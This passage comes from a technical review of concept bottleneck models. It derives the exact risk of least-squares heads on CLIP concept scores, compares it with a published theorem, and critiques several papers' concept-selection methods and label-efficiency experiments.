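The 3/8 is the correct risk for a different procedure, which fits weights to the full embedding and then projects them onto the concept span. For that one image, the minimum-norm fit gives the weights (0.36, 0.48), and projecting them leaves (0.36, 0). The correct concept weight is 1, so the squared error is 0.64² ≈ 0.41. If the training embedding makes an angle θ with the concept, this error is sin⁴θ, which averages 3/8 over all angles.

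Theorem 1 describes training an embedding classifier and then deleting the part of its weights that lies outside the concept span. By then the minimum-norm rule has already spread weight over irrelevant directions, and deleting it doesn't restore the weight missing from the relevant ones. A CBM applies the restriction before fitting, as do the CBMs in the paper's own experiments, which fit linear regression to the concept scores. With d = 512, 50 concepts, ε = 0 and 50 examples, Theorem 1 gives a risk of 0.82, whereas least squares on the 50 noiseless scores recovers the target exactly because it has 50 equations for 50 unknowns.

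### The correct risk

In *Two models of double descent for weak features*, Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2020) derived the exact risk of least squares fitted on only some of the variables that determine the label. They wanted to explain double descent, in which test error rises as a model grows and then falls again. Their inputs are independent standard Gaussian variables, and the labels may contain noise of variance σ².

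Their result carries over to concepts if the embeddings are Gaussian and the concept directions are orthonormal, meaning that each has length one and all are at right angles to one another. One can then rotate the axes so that the first k of them are the concept directions. A standard Gaussian looks the same after a rotation, so using k concept scores is the same as using k of the d variables, and the squared weight of the omitted variables is ε. The risk of the CBM is

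(ε + σ²) · [1 + k / (n − k − 1)] if n ≥ k + 2

(‖w*‖² − ε)(1 − n/k) + (ε + σ²) · [1 + n / (k − n − 1)] if n ≤ k − 2

and infinite if n is within one of k. Setting k = d and ε = 0 gives the embedding classifier.

In both lines, ε reduces the share of the target that the concepts capture and otherwise appears only in combination with σ². The omitted directions are independent of the concept scores, so what the concepts miss affects the head in the same way as random label noise. The saving comes from the factor 1 − n/k in the second line. It has the same form as the embedding classifier's 1 − n/d, but here n examples have to cover k dimensions rather than d. Once n exceeds k, that term disappears, and only the noise from the missing part still hurts performance.

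The table compares the risks for d = 512, k = 50, ε = 0.2 and noiseless labels. The last column uses a standard large-sample approximation for the best ridge penalty. Without label noise, ridge can't improve the embedding classifier in this setting, so the embedding classifier's column applies with or without ridge.

| Labelled examples | Embedding classifier | Theorem 1's formula | Least squares on concept scores | Concept scores with the best ridge penalty |
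|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| 50 | 0.90 | 0.86 | infinite | 0.51 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| 400 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

With n labelled examples, the embedding classifier has a risk of 1 − n/512, so it needs about 305 examples to reach the 0.40 that the CBM reaches with 100. The concept set therefore saves about 205 labels. According to Theorem 1's formula, the CBM's 100 examples would be equivalent to only 136 for the embedding classifier. The CBM's risk never falls below 0.2, which the embedding classifier reaches with about 410 examples, so no number of labels makes the CBM better than an embedding classifier trained on that many.

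For very small n, the CBM's advantage over the embedding classifier is about (n/k)(1 − k/d − 2ε), while Theorem 1 gives (n/d)(1 − k/d − 2ε). Both formulas have the same break-even ε, but the correct advantage is d/k times as large, or about ten times in this example. At five labels, it is 0.048 rather than 0.005.

Real concept directions are not orthonormal. For example, the vectors for "floppy ears" and "droopy ears" are not at right angles. With more examples than concepts (n > k) and no ridge penalty, this makes no difference, because least squares gives the same predictions for any set of directions with the same span. With fewer examples than concepts, or with a ridge penalty, overlapping directions do change the result.

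### The error peak near n = k

The infinite risk is easiest to understand with one concept and one training image. Suppose the image has a concept score of 0.01, and features that the concept misses add 0.5 to its label. Least squares divides the label by the score, so the missing part adds 50 to the fitted weight and makes the predictions for other images very wrong. Scores this close to zero are rare, but the error grows so fast as the score approaches zero that the average risk over training sets is infinite. Even so, half of the training sets in this one-concept case add less than ε to the risk.

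With 50 concepts and about 50 images, some combination of concepts will nearly always vary very little in the training set, and least squares divides by that small variation, which can make the weights large. Every combination varies enough to avoid this when there are many more images than concepts. When there are far fewer images than concepts, the minimum-norm rule keeps the weights small.

In the example, the CBM outperforms the embedding classifier with up to 34 labelled examples, performs worse from 35 to 65, and outperforms it again from 66 to 394. N1 in Definition 1 is therefore only 34, even though most of the saving comes at larger numbers of examples.

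With a ridge penalty of λ, the one-concept calculation multiplies by s/(s² + λ) instead of dividing by the score s. When λ = 0.1, the missing part adds 0.05 to the weight instead of 50. As Belkin and colleagues mention, Hastie and colleagues showed that the best penalty removes the double-descent shape. The risk at 50 examples is then about 0.51, and N1 rises to about 395.

The best ridge penalty also loosens the break-even condition. With very few examples, the limit on ε becomes about 1 − √(k/d), which is 0.69 for 50 concepts instead of 0.45. The limit rises because ridge keeps the head from closely fitting labels whose variation it mostly can't predict from the concepts, whereas unpenalised least squares fits every label exactly. Someone with 20 photos can't reliably find the best penalty, so the practical limit is probably between the two.

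### How many concepts to use

Suppose one candidate set has 20 concepts and misses 40% of the target, and another has 200 concepts and misses 5%. At 50 examples, the small set has a risk of 0.68 and the large one 0.78. At 400 examples, the small set's risk is still 0.42, because it can't go below 0.4, while the large set's has fallen to 0.10. The embedding classifier's risk is 0.90 at 50 examples and 0.22 at 400, so by then the small set is worse than using no concepts.

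The large set first overtakes the small one at 132 examples. It falls behind again near 200, where its error peaks, and stays ahead from 227 onwards.

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar advise using small concept sets when labels are scarce and larger ones when they are plentiful, and their experiments on real images show the same pattern. The correct formula supports this advice better than their Theorem 1 does. For the two sets above, with 50 examples, the theorem's formula gives 0.89 for the small set and 0.86 for the large one, which puts them in the wrong order. It undervalues small sets because it divides the gain by d when it should divide by k.

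The exact risk also gives a rule for adding a single concept. When n is larger than k + 2 and there is no ridge penalty, a new concept lowers the risk only if it removes more than a fraction

1 / (n − k − 1)

of the ε + σ² that the current set leaves unexplained. With 50 concepts and 60 examples, the new concept has to remove more than 11% of it. With 100 examples about 2% is enough, and with 400 about 0.3%. This fixes N0 in Definition 1. If a 51st concept lowers ε from 0.20 to 0.19, it removes 5%, so it starts to help at 72 examples and keeps helping after that.

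A concept at right angles to the target explains none of it, so adding one raises the risk at all of these sample sizes. Adding an exact combination of the other concepts does not raise the risk, because both formulas depend on the dimension of the span, which stays the same. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar wrongly say that it does, reasoning that it increases the count |C| in their formula. Two real phrases never have exactly dependent vectors, though. "Droopy ears" would add a dimension containing whatever distinguishes it from "floppy ears" in the embedding. That small difference usually has little to do with the label, so the advice to remove near-duplicates still holds.

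The claim that misspecification is negligible when n is small does not hold. The formula also applies only up to n = d, so it cannot describe the limit as n goes to infinity, which Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar use to explain the advantage of larger concept sets. In the noiseless setting, the embedding classifier has zero risk once n reaches d, so any CBM with ε above zero has higher risk from then on.

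### Noisy labels and real embeddings

Label noise changes the comparison a great deal. If the noise has variance 0.1 and the other numbers from the table stay the same, the CBM has a risk of 0.34 at 400 examples and the embedding classifier 0.68, where before they were practically tied. Both figures include the 0.1 that no model can remove. The embedding classifier is approaching its error peak at 512 examples. With the best ridge penalty for each model, the gap narrows to 0.34 against about 0.48, but it doesn't close, because the embedding classifier still has to estimate ten times as many weights from noisy data.

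Ordinary class labels behave like noisy ones. If a plane separates cats from dogs perfectly and the embeddings are Gaussian, the best linear prediction of the labels +1 and −1 still leaves 1 − 2/π, or about 36%, of their variance unexplained. This unexplained part isn't independent noise, so the formulas apply only approximately, but the noiseless comparison probably still understates how long a CBM stays ahead as labelled data grows. A model with a large squared error can also classify most images correctly, because accuracy depends only on the sign of the prediction.

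The isotropy assumption probably has the opposite effect. Real embeddings vary much more in some directions than in others, and a classifier that learns the high-variance directions first behaves as if it had fewer dimensions. Belkin and colleagues cite a risk bound by Bartlett and colleagues that uses "effective dimensions", which depend on how the variance is spread. As a rough illustration, suppose that CLIP's 512 dimensions behaved like 100. The embedding classifier's risk at 25 examples would fall from 0.95 to 0.75, below the 0.81 of the unpenalised CBM in the table.

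An alternative to such formulas is to measure the risk at a few small sample sizes and extrapolate. Radhakrishnan and colleagues did this for a model much like a CBM. They trained a model to recognise 1,000 kinds of object, then used its 1,000 outputs as the input to a second model for another task, such as recognising flowers. Accuracy closely followed the curve a log n + b on all four of their target datasets, and fitting a and b to the five smallest sample sizes predicted the accuracy at large ones to within 2%. Fitting one such curve for a CBM and another for an embedding classifier would give an estimate of the sample size at which their accuracies cross, without any assumption about ε or isotropy. The method needs enough labels to fit the curves, and a log n + b must fail at large enough n, because accuracy can't exceed 100%.

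### Bounds for more general models

An exact formula is only possible in simple settings. For neural networks, theorists mostly prove upper bounds on the risk, which cover many more models but are less informative about each. A classical bound uses the VC dimension, a measure of how many different labellings a family of models can fit. For linear classifiers without a constant term, it equals the number of weights. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) gives the bound as the training error plus a term of order √(D log n / n), where D is the VC dimension and n is the number of examples, and notes that it is uninformative for large families of models. With 100 examples and constants ignored, this term is about 1.5 for a CBM with 50 concepts and 4.9 for a 512-dimensional probe. The bound ranks the two correctly, but both values are above 1, the highest possible error rate,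 so it doesn't limit the error of either model.

Huang, Lai and Yue (2025, revised 2026), in *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, apply this kind of argument to a CBM with an extra training penalty. The penalty encourages the network's internal filters to form groups whose members respond to the same images. This restricts the model, which can reduce the complexity term in the bound but can also raise the training error. They prove that the bound improves if the complexity term falls by more than the training error rises. They assume a bounded loss and don't calculate the generic quantity they use to measure complexity, so their proof can't be used to check in advance whether this condition holds.

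Their experiments concern savings in concept labels rather than class labels. On the CUB bird photographs, an ordinary CBM's accuracy fell from 0.653 to 0.104 when only 10% of the concept labels were available. With the penalty, it fell from 0.687 to 0.635. Each figure comes from a single training run. CBMs that take their concepts from CLIP don't need concept labels.

Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, use a PAC-Bayes bound, which measures complexity by how far training moves a model from where it started. One chooses a probability distribution P over the model's parameters before seeing the data, and training produces another distribution, Q. With probability at least 1 − δ,

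R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + √{[KL(Q ‖ P) + log(2√N/δ)] / (2N)}

where R̂ is the average loss on the N training examples. Galliamov and colleagues add a penalty to the CBM's training loss, β times the mutual information between the input and the concept scores, so that the scores carry less information that isn't about the concepts. Their Theorem 2 states that for small enough β, the true risk of the penalised model is lower than the ordinary CBM's bound by some amount Δ.

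This result is weaker than it may sound because it compares the penalised model's risk with a bound on the ordinary CBM's risk. If that bound is 0.9 and Δ is 0.1, the penalised model's risk is at most 0.8, but the ordinary CBM's actual risk could be 0.3. The proof also has two gaps. It replaces the mutual information with an upper bound, KL(Q ‖ P), and then treats minimising one as minimising the other. A model could lower the mutual information without lowering KL(Q ‖ P), which the proof requires to fall.

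The other gap is that the standard theorem requires a bounded loss, while Galliamov and colleagues use cross-entropy, which has no upper limit. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025), for example, states the theorem for losses between 0 and 1, but a model that gives the correct class a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a cross-entropy loss of 6.9.

Even a correct bound of this form is of little use for small samples. If KL(Q ‖ P) is 50 and δ is 0.05, the complexity term is about 1.2 with 20 examples, which exceeds the largest possible loss. The penalty may still work. On CUB it raised the class accuracy of a jointly trained CBM from 0.708 to about 0.727, and on aPY, a dataset of everyday objects with attribute labels, from 0.797 to as much as 0.860. On AwA2, a dataset of animals, several variants did slightly worse with it.

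Two papers calculate the error of Bayesian CBMs. *Bayesian Generalization Error in Linear Neural Networks with Concept Bottleneck Structure* (2023) gives the exact error of three-layer linear networks in the limit of many examples. *Upper Bound of Bayesian Generalization Error in Partial Concept Bottleneck Model (CBM)* (2024) shows that a partial CBM, in which only some middle-layer units represent named concepts, generalises better than a standard CBM. Both results apply to large samples, so they don't show where a CBM overtakes an embedding classifier when labels are scarce.

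Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees*, ask how many concept labels are needed to learn the concepts themselves. They first use unlabelled data to find the variables that generate the images, such as an object's position and colour. They then use labelled examples to match these variables to concepts, through a regression that pushes most coefficients to zero. The error in the coefficients shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of labelled examples, and the number of labels needed grows only slowly with the number of variables.

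The guarantee assumes that the first step recovers the variables perfectly, up to their order and a transformation of each one. It also assumes Gaussian noise and correlations below 1/14 between any two variables, which the parts of real animals would hardly satisfy. Its constants are large. For 50 variables with correlations of at most 1/28, each equal to its concept except for noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the theorem requires about 3,200 labelled examples to guarantee with 95% probability that all 50 matches are correct. The guarantee is very cautious, since Fokkema and colleagues report good experimental results with far fewer labels. It also covers only errors in the concepts, and a CBM built on them would still need class labels to train its head.

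## Generating and selecting the concepts

A good concept set covers most of the target (low ε) with few directions (small k). To find one, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar ask a language model for many candidates and then prune them with labelled data:

1. Ask GPT-4 for a fixed number of concepts per class that would help tell the classes apart. The prompt rules out anything that needs sound or video.
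2. Trim each answer to the property itself, so that "animal with floppy ears" becomes "floppy ears", which suits CLIP better.
3. Compute each candidate's scores on the images, sort the scores into bins, and drop the candidate if the entropy of the bins is below a threshold. The entropy is zero when every image falls in the same bin.
4. Draw one of the remaining candidates, train the head with and without it, and keep it only if the error on held-out images falls.
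5. Repeat until ε is low enough.

The candidate list limits how low ε can go, because a property that GPT-4 never generates can't enter the set later. The entropy filter removes scores that barely vary, and the risk test keeps k small. The stopping rule is harder to apply, because ε depends on the true target, which nobody knows. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar stopped at 20, 30 or 50 concepts instead. In each round of that experiment, they added the candidate for each class that gave the lowest error.

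### The reversed inequality

The paper prints the condition for keeping a concept as

R̂(f_Cᵢ) − R̂(f_Cᵢ₋₁) > R_m

where R̂ is the estimated risk, Cᵢ is the set with the new concept, Cᵢ₋₁ is the set without it, and R_m is a threshold, which is zero in the experiments. Read literally, this keeps a concept only if it makes the model worse. Elsewhere in the paper, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar explain that they keep a concept if it lowers the estimated risk, so the two terms on the left should change places.

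The candidates in the table below come from the paper's list of 25 for cats and dogs, but the numbers are invented. Dogs are labeled +1 and cats −1, in equal numbers, so a model with no concepts has a squared error of 1. The entropy threshold is 0.1, as in the paper's experiment.

| Candidate drawn | Entropy | Error without it | Error with it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floppy ears | 1.6 | 1.00 | 0.72 | Keep |
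| Wagging tail | 0.06 | – | – | Drop |
| Pointy ears | 1.5 | 0.72 | 0.58 | Keep |
| Sharp, pointy ears | 1.5 | 0.58 | 0.59 | Drop |
| Long, narrow snout | 1.4 | 0.58 | 0.51 | Keep |

"Wagging tail" fails because 99% of its scores are in one bin. "Sharp, pointy ears" adds almost nothing to "pointy ears", and fitting another weight adds noise. If "sharp, pointy ears" had come up first, it would probably have stayed and "pointy ears" would have been dropped. The inequality as printed would reject all three useful concepts and keep only "sharp, pointy ears".

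The entropy filter is lenient. With a threshold of 0.1, a candidate passes if at least about 2% of the images fall outside its main bin. The filter also doesn't use the label, so "indoors" would pass easily.

### How hard to prune

The least-squares rule for adding a concept has a threshold of 1/(n − k − 1), so a concept that removes 2% of what a set of 20 leaves unexplained is worth adding at 100 labelled examples but not at 40. The risk test adjusts for the number of examples automatically, but only if the trial heads train on as many as the final head will. If they train on thousands of images, the test will accept concepts that hurt a head trained on 40.

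A threshold of zero also lets useless concepts in by luck. When there are many more photos than concepts, adding a candidate whose scores are unrelated to the label still lowers the held-out error about 40% of the time with a single split into 70% for training and 30% for testing. Averaging over many random splits reduces this to about 12%. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar used five random seeds, so their rate should fall somewhere in between. If 15 of the 25 candidates were useless, between two and six of them would get in. More photos don't change these percentages, because the lucky gains and the error added by a useless weight shrink at the same rate. Raising R_m above zero would keep more useless concepts out.

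### Where greedy selection fails

Twenty-five candidate concepts form about 34 million sets, so testing every set is impractical. Greedy selection adds one concept at a time and requires fitting only a few models per candidate, but it misses concepts that work only in combination, as in the XOR example.

It also never removes a concept. "Large body" might enter early because dogs tend to be larger than cats. Once "floppy ears" and "long, narrow snout" are in the set, it may no longer help, but the model must still fit a weight for it. A simple remedy is a backward pass, which tries deleting each concept in turn and keeps the deletion if the held-out error falls.

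In *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, Feng and colleagues (2024) propose a more thorough search. Their method, BC-LLM, estimates a probability distribution over concept sets instead of choosing a single set. A language model suggests replacements for a concept in the set, and the algorithm accepts or rejects them based on how well the new set explains the labelled data. The algorithm sometimes accepts a slightly worse set, so it can recover from an early mistake. Feng and colleagues report that BC-LLM outperforms other interpretable models on images, text and tables, and sometimes outperforms black-box models.

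### Scoring discriminability and coverage

Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *Language in a Bottle*, avoid training a head for every candidate. Their method, LaBo, has GPT-3 write 500 sentences about each class, splits them into short phrases, and selects a fixed number of phrases per class. For a class y with candidates S_y, it looks for the subset C_y that maximises

F(C_y) = α Σ_{c ∈ C_y} D(c) + β Σ_{s ∈ S_y} max_{c ∈ C_y} φ(s, c)

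D measures discriminability, which is how unevenly a phrase's scores are spread over the classes. It is calculated by averaging the phrase's CLIP scores within each class, dividing each average by the sum of the averages to get shares, and taking the negative entropy of the shares. If "floppy ears" averages 0.25 on dogs and 0.20 on cats, the shares are 0.56 and 0.44, and D is −0.687. A phrase with equal averages would have a D of −0.693, which is only 0.006 lower, so the choice of α matters a lot.

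The other sum measures coverage. For each candidate s, it adds φ, the cosine similarity between the text embeddings of s and the closest selected phrase. Suppose the candidates are "floppy ears", "droopy ears" and "long, narrow snout". The two ear phrases have a similarity of 0.95, and each has a similarity of 0.6 with the snout phrase. Selecting only "floppy ears" gives a coverage of 1 + 0.95 + 0.6 = 2.55. Adding "droopy ears" raises it to 2.60, while adding the snout phrase instead raises it to 2.95.

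F is submodular, meaning that a phrase adds less to a larger set than to a smaller one. Greedy selection reaches at least 63% of a submodular function's best possible value if adding a phrase never lowers the function. Yang and colleagues claim a guarantee of this kind, but D is never positive, so adding a phrase can lower F. Adding the logarithm of the number of classes to every D would fix this without changing which phrases the algorithm picks. The guarantee would still apply only to F, not to accuracy.

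Yang and colleagues compared their rule with simpler ones on 11 datasets. The table gives the average test accuracy in percent.

| Selection rule | 1 image per class | 4 per class | 16 per class | All images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 59.2 | 70.4 | 78.3 | 85.1 |
| Highest CLIP score on the class's images | 54.6 | 67.2 | 77.3 | 84.9 |
| Coverage only | 59.7 | 70.8 | 78.9 | 85.6 |
| Discriminability only | 61.0 | 70.9 | 77.9 | 85.3 |
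| Both | 63.0 | 71.9 | 79.1 | 85.7 |

The full rule beats random selection by 3.8 points with one image per class, but by less than one point with all the images. Random selection does well partly because it draws from phrases that GPT-3 wrote for the right class. Choosing the phrases with the highest CLIP scores is worse than choosing at random, perhaps because the top phrases repeat one another.

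The full rule improved accuracy but selected concepts that CLIP matched to images less reliably. Yang and colleagues showed people the ten images that CLIP ranked highest for a concept and asked which ones it described. People chose 14.1% of the images for concepts selected by the full rule and 22.5% for concepts selected at random. The rule favours specific phrases, which are harder for CLIP to recognise.

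### Removing near-duplicates

The label-free CBMs of Oikarinen and colleagues use simpler filters. They drop phrases that are long, closely resemble a class name or another phrase, or match the training images poorly according to CLIP. Sammani and colleagues filter class names more strictly. For the class "tiger shark", they also remove "tiger", "shark", "fish" and "animal", since a concept that nearly names the class would make the bottleneck pointless.

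Differently worded concepts can have nearly identical CLIP scores. In *Partially Shared Concept Bottleneck Models*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026) therefore list each concept's scores on all the training images and merge two concepts when the cosine similarity between their lists exceeds a threshold, which they set between 0.9996 and 0.9999. The threshold needs to be very close to 1 because raw CLIP scores are positive and close together. If they average 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.02, two uncorrelated concepts already have a cosine similarity of about 0.994, and thresholds of 0.9996 and 0.9999 correspond to correlations of about 0.94 and 0.98. Subtracting each concept's average score first would make the threshold easier to interpret.

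A merged concept applies to every class that either original belonged to, so "two wings" can describe both airplanes and birds. Zhao and colleagues also limit how many concepts may belong to one class alone. Accuracy rose sharply when they raised this limit from zero to one and levelled off after two. Sharing concepts between related classes gave higher accuracy than a separate list for each class or a single list for all classes.

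### Choosing concepts that reconstruct the images

Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026), in *Concepts from Representations*, select concepts without using labels at all. They look for the set whose text embeddings, added together with suitable weights, best reconstruct the image embeddings. At each step, their algorithm adds the concept that reduces the total squared error most. For image embeddings xᵢ, the reduction is

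Σᵢ (r · xᵢ)² / ‖r‖²

where r is the part of the new concept's vector at right angles to all the concepts already chosen. If r is zero, the concept is an exact combination of the others, and the algorithm drops it. (Their pseudocode also has a reversed sign. Its first step picks the concept with the largest error, though every later step picks the smallest.)

In their tests, this rule beat both random selection and clustering, most clearly for small sets. But a direction that explains much of the variation between images may have nothing to do with the label. Suppose the embedding has two numbers, one for setting with a variance of 4 and one for ears with a variance of 1, and only ears determine the label. The algorithm picks setting first, because that leaves an average error of 1 instead of 4. A CBM with only that concept would have no information about the label.

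### Accuracy and set size

Gong and colleagues found that accuracy, averaged over CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the CUB bird dataset, was reasonable with 50 concepts and nearly stopped improving at 300. These datasets have between about 4,000 and 45,000 training images, so the result doesn't show how many concepts to use with 20 photos. Their main models use far more concepts and combine at least 650 of them to reconstruct each image's 768-dimensional embedding, so the bottleneck rules out very little.

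Larger concept sets helped LaBo most when labels were scarce, which seems to contradict the advice to use small sets in that case. With one labelled image per class, average accuracy rose from 41.9% with one concept per class to 58.0% with ten and 63.0% with 50. With all the images, it rose only from 79.0% with one concept per class to 85.7% with 50. The larger sets probably helped because LaBo's head doesn't learn its weights from scratch. Each phrase starts with a higher weight for the class that GPT-3 wrote it for, so a larger set brings in more prior knowledge. The least-squares formulas, and the advice that follows from them, apply to heads that learn every weight from the labels.

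Across methods, larger concept sets don't reliably give higher accuracy. Zhao and colleagues compared several CBMs on 11 datasets with the same CLIP model. The accuracies below are averages of their per-dataset results and differ by up to 2.3 points from the averages they report.

| Method | Average number of concepts | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Incremental residual CBM | 291 | 71.8 |
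| Partially shared CBM | 545 | 78.4 |
| Label-free CBM | 718 | 72.2 |
| LaBo | 7,900 | 75.1 |

The methods also differ in how they produce concept scores, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the number of concepts. Within Zhao and colleagues' method, a stricter filter cut the average number of concepts from 545 to 145 and accuracy from 78.4% to 57.6%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect either, because the filter's threshold also determines which images count as showing a concept.

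### Where the candidates come from

Language models often suggest concepts that no photograph can show. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar asked GPT-4 for visible properties only, but its list for CIFAR-10 includes "purring", "barking", "night vision" and "hollow bones". Debole and colleagues found similar phrases in the lists that three published CBMs used for bird species, even after filtering. The label-free CBM's list included "a Mohs hardness of 10", which is the hardness of diamond. LaBo's had a phrase about being named after the painter Grandma Moses, and VLG-CBM's had "a trackpad or mouse".

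Selection removes few non-visual or nonsensical concepts. In Yang and colleagues' human evaluation, 4.8% of LaBo's most heavily weighted concepts were non-visual and 8.0% made no sense, compared with 5.6% and 9.6% under random selection. Testing whether a concept lowers risk doesn't reliably catch them either. If CLIP associates the word "barking" with pictures of dogs, the concept's score varies between images and helps predict the label, so the concept passes both the entropy filter and the risk test.

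Concepts can also come from a general vocabulary. Sammani and colleagues compared the 20,000 most common English words with concepts from a language model, using four image classifiers on ImageNet. The common words gave higher accuracy with all four, by 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points. With a ViT-B/16 classifier, for example, accuracy was 79.3% with the common words and 76.4% with the language model's concepts.

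We can learn little from this result about learning from few labels, because their method doesn't train the head. It calculates the weights from the similarity between each concept and each class name. If C is the matrix of concept vectors, the CBM differs from the classifier it imitates only by a factor CᵀC in the middle, so the two are the same when CᵀC is the identity matrix. Their text embeddings have 384 dimensions, which 20,000 words can span. The general list may have performed better because it distorted the original classifier less, not because its words were better concepts.

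General words also produce odd explanations. Sammani and colleagues' model linked the class "drake", a male duck, to "Rihanna" and "lyric", because the text encoder associated "drake" more strongly with the musician than with the bird. These words had almost no effect on the prediction. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, one model's main reasons for classifying a bird included "Debian" and "Turkmenistan".

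Gong and colleagues take their candidate concepts from the images. They train a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks each embedding into a small number of active components. For each component, one model describes the 20 images that activate it most, and another turns the descriptions into short phrases and rates them from 1 to 10. They keep only phrases rated above 6. With the same selection algorithm, these candidates gave higher accuracy than either a language model's list or a core list of words from the dictionary database WordNet. This is a fairer test of concept sources than the ImageNet comparison because it compares the sources at equal set sizes.

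### The labels that selection uses

Selecting concepts by risk takes labelled data, which should count towards the labels a CBM needs. For CIFAR-10, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar estimated risk on a 50/50 split of the 50,000 labelled training images, then trained heads on as few as 40. Their experiment measures how few labels a head needs once someone has found good concepts, and leaves out the labels used to find them. Using this many labels is easier to justify if many later tasks can use the same concepts.

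LaBo's discriminability score needs less data, because with one labelled image per class it uses only those images. But Yang and colleagues also tuned α, β and the training settings on a separate development set, which for CIFAR-10 contains 5,000 labelled images. Gong and colleagues' selection uses no labels, but it uses every training image, even in their few-shot tests. That is a smaller problem in practice, since unlabelled images are usually easy to get.

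With only 20 labelled photos, it is probably better to choose a short list of concepts by hand or with filters that need no labels, and to save the labels for training the head. Running the whole selection on those 20 with a 70/30 split would leave 14 photos to train each trial head and six to measure its error, which is too few to rank 25 candidates reliably.

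## Testing for a saving in labelled data

If the theory is right, a CBM with well-chosen concepts should outperform the embedding classifier when labels are scarce and do worse once there are enough labels. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar tested this mainly on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as frogs, ships and trucks. They started with 40 training images, doubled the number repeatedly up to 5,120, and finished with 10,000. At each size they drew ten random training samples and tested on the same set of 10,000 test images. Both kinds of model used CLIP ViT-B/32 and linear regression with an exact solver.

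GPT-4 supplied 20 candidate concepts per class. The three concept sets contained two, three or five of these per class, or 20, 30 and 50 in total. The CBMs beat the embedding classifier when there were few labels. The smaller sets did best with fewer than about 100 images, and the larger ones with more than about 200. (The caption attaches these two numbers to the concept sets, but no set had more than 50 concepts, so they must be numbers of images.)

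Three further tests used five random samples at each size, with equal numbers of images per class. They covered the 200 bird species of CUB, the 101 dishes of Food-101 and the 47 textures of the Describable Textures Dataset (DTD). On all three, the CBM did better than the embedding classifier with fewer than ten images per class, and worse with more.

The crossover matches the theory, but the design of the experiments favours the CBM.

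### Labels the baseline never saw

The embedding classifier learned from as few as 40 labels, while the CBM apparently also benefited from the 50,000 labels used to select its concepts. This reading fits the paper's description of fixed concept sets, with the smaller sets contained in the larger ones. The paper's wording could also mean that the selection used only each small training sample, but then each sample would have its own concepts.

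A list of concepts can carry a lot of information about labels. There are about 10⁴² ways to choose five phrases out of 20 for each of ten classes, so the choice could encode up to 139 bits. Forty labels from ten classes carry at most 133 bits. The choice surely encodes far less than its limit, but that amount is not guaranteed to be small.

When Yang and colleagues tested LaBo with one image per class, even the version with randomly selected phrases was 7.5 points more accurate than a linear probe, so phrase selection probably explains only part of a CBM's advantage.

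Another experiment by Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar may show the value of the selection labels more directly. On CIFAR-10, they compared their concept sets with sets chosen by the label-free CBM's filters, using the same GPT-4 prompt, CLIP model and type of head. Their sets led by 7.3 to 17.7 percentage points across the training sizes. They attribute the lead to their selection method, but that method, unlike the filters, learned from class labels. Running the selection only on the images that train the head would show how much of the lead remains.

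The adapted label-free model may also have been weaker than the original. Gong and colleagues tested the published label-free CBM on CIFAR-10 with a different CLIP model and all the labels. It reached 86.4%, and a linear probe reached 88.8%. A CBM that beat the label-free CBM by 7.3 points in that comparison would also beat the probe by almost five, which would be surprising with that many labels.

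### A baseline near its error peak

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar mention no ridge penalty for these heads. Without one, the error of a 512-dimensional classifier peaks near 512 examples, between the tested sizes of 320 and 640. The table shows how much this could matter by applying the least-squares formulas to a set of 50 concepts that misses 20% of the target, with label noise of variance 0.1. The values are theoretical squared errors, not results on CIFAR-10.

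| Labelled examples | CBM with 50 concepts, no penalty | Embedding classifier, no penalty | Embedding classifier, best ridge penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 0.44 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 320 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| 640 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 1,280 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

At 640 examples, which model has the lower error depends on the penalty. Tuning the CBM as well would hardly change its error at that size, because there are many more examples than concepts. At 160 examples the penalty makes almost no difference, so a weak baseline can't explain an advantage with very few examples. A poorly chosen penalty should also hurt accuracy less than squared error.

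The peak might explain more of the results on the other datasets. If their embedding classifiers also had no penalty, the peak would fall at 512 examples, which is 2.6 images per class on CUB, 5.1 on Food-101 and 10.9 on DTD. The first two values are within the range where the CBM did better, and the third is just above it.

The concept heads' error also peaks, near 20, 30 and 50 images. At 40 images, the formulas multiply whatever the concepts leave unexplained by 5.4 for a set of 50 concepts and by 2.1 for a set of 20. Some of the small sets' advantage with 40 images therefore comes from the lack of a penalty, and the set of 50 might have done just as well with a tuned penalty.

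### LaBo against a tuned probe

Yang and colleagues compared LaBo with a stronger baseline, a linear probe (logistic regression on the embedding) with a tuned penalty. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, on their 11 datasets. The last column gives an estimate of how many images per class the probe would need to match LaBo, interpolated between the tested sizes on a logarithmic scale.

| Images per class | Linear probe | LaBo | Images per class for the probe to match LaBo |
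|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.7 | 63.4 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 65.1 | 68.1 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 72.3 | 72.1 | 3.9 |
| 8 | 77.4 | 76.2 | 6.8 |
| 16 | 81.5 | 79.1 | 10.7 |
| All | 87.4 | 85.7 | – |

With one image per class, LaBo leads the probe by 11.7 points, but the probe can close that gap with about 0.8 extra images per class. That would be eight labels on CIFAR-10 and about 800 on a task with 1,000 classes. With 16 images per class, LaBo does only as well as a probe trained on 11 per class. Averaged over all six training-set sizes, LaBo leads by 1.5 points, although it is ahead at only two of them.

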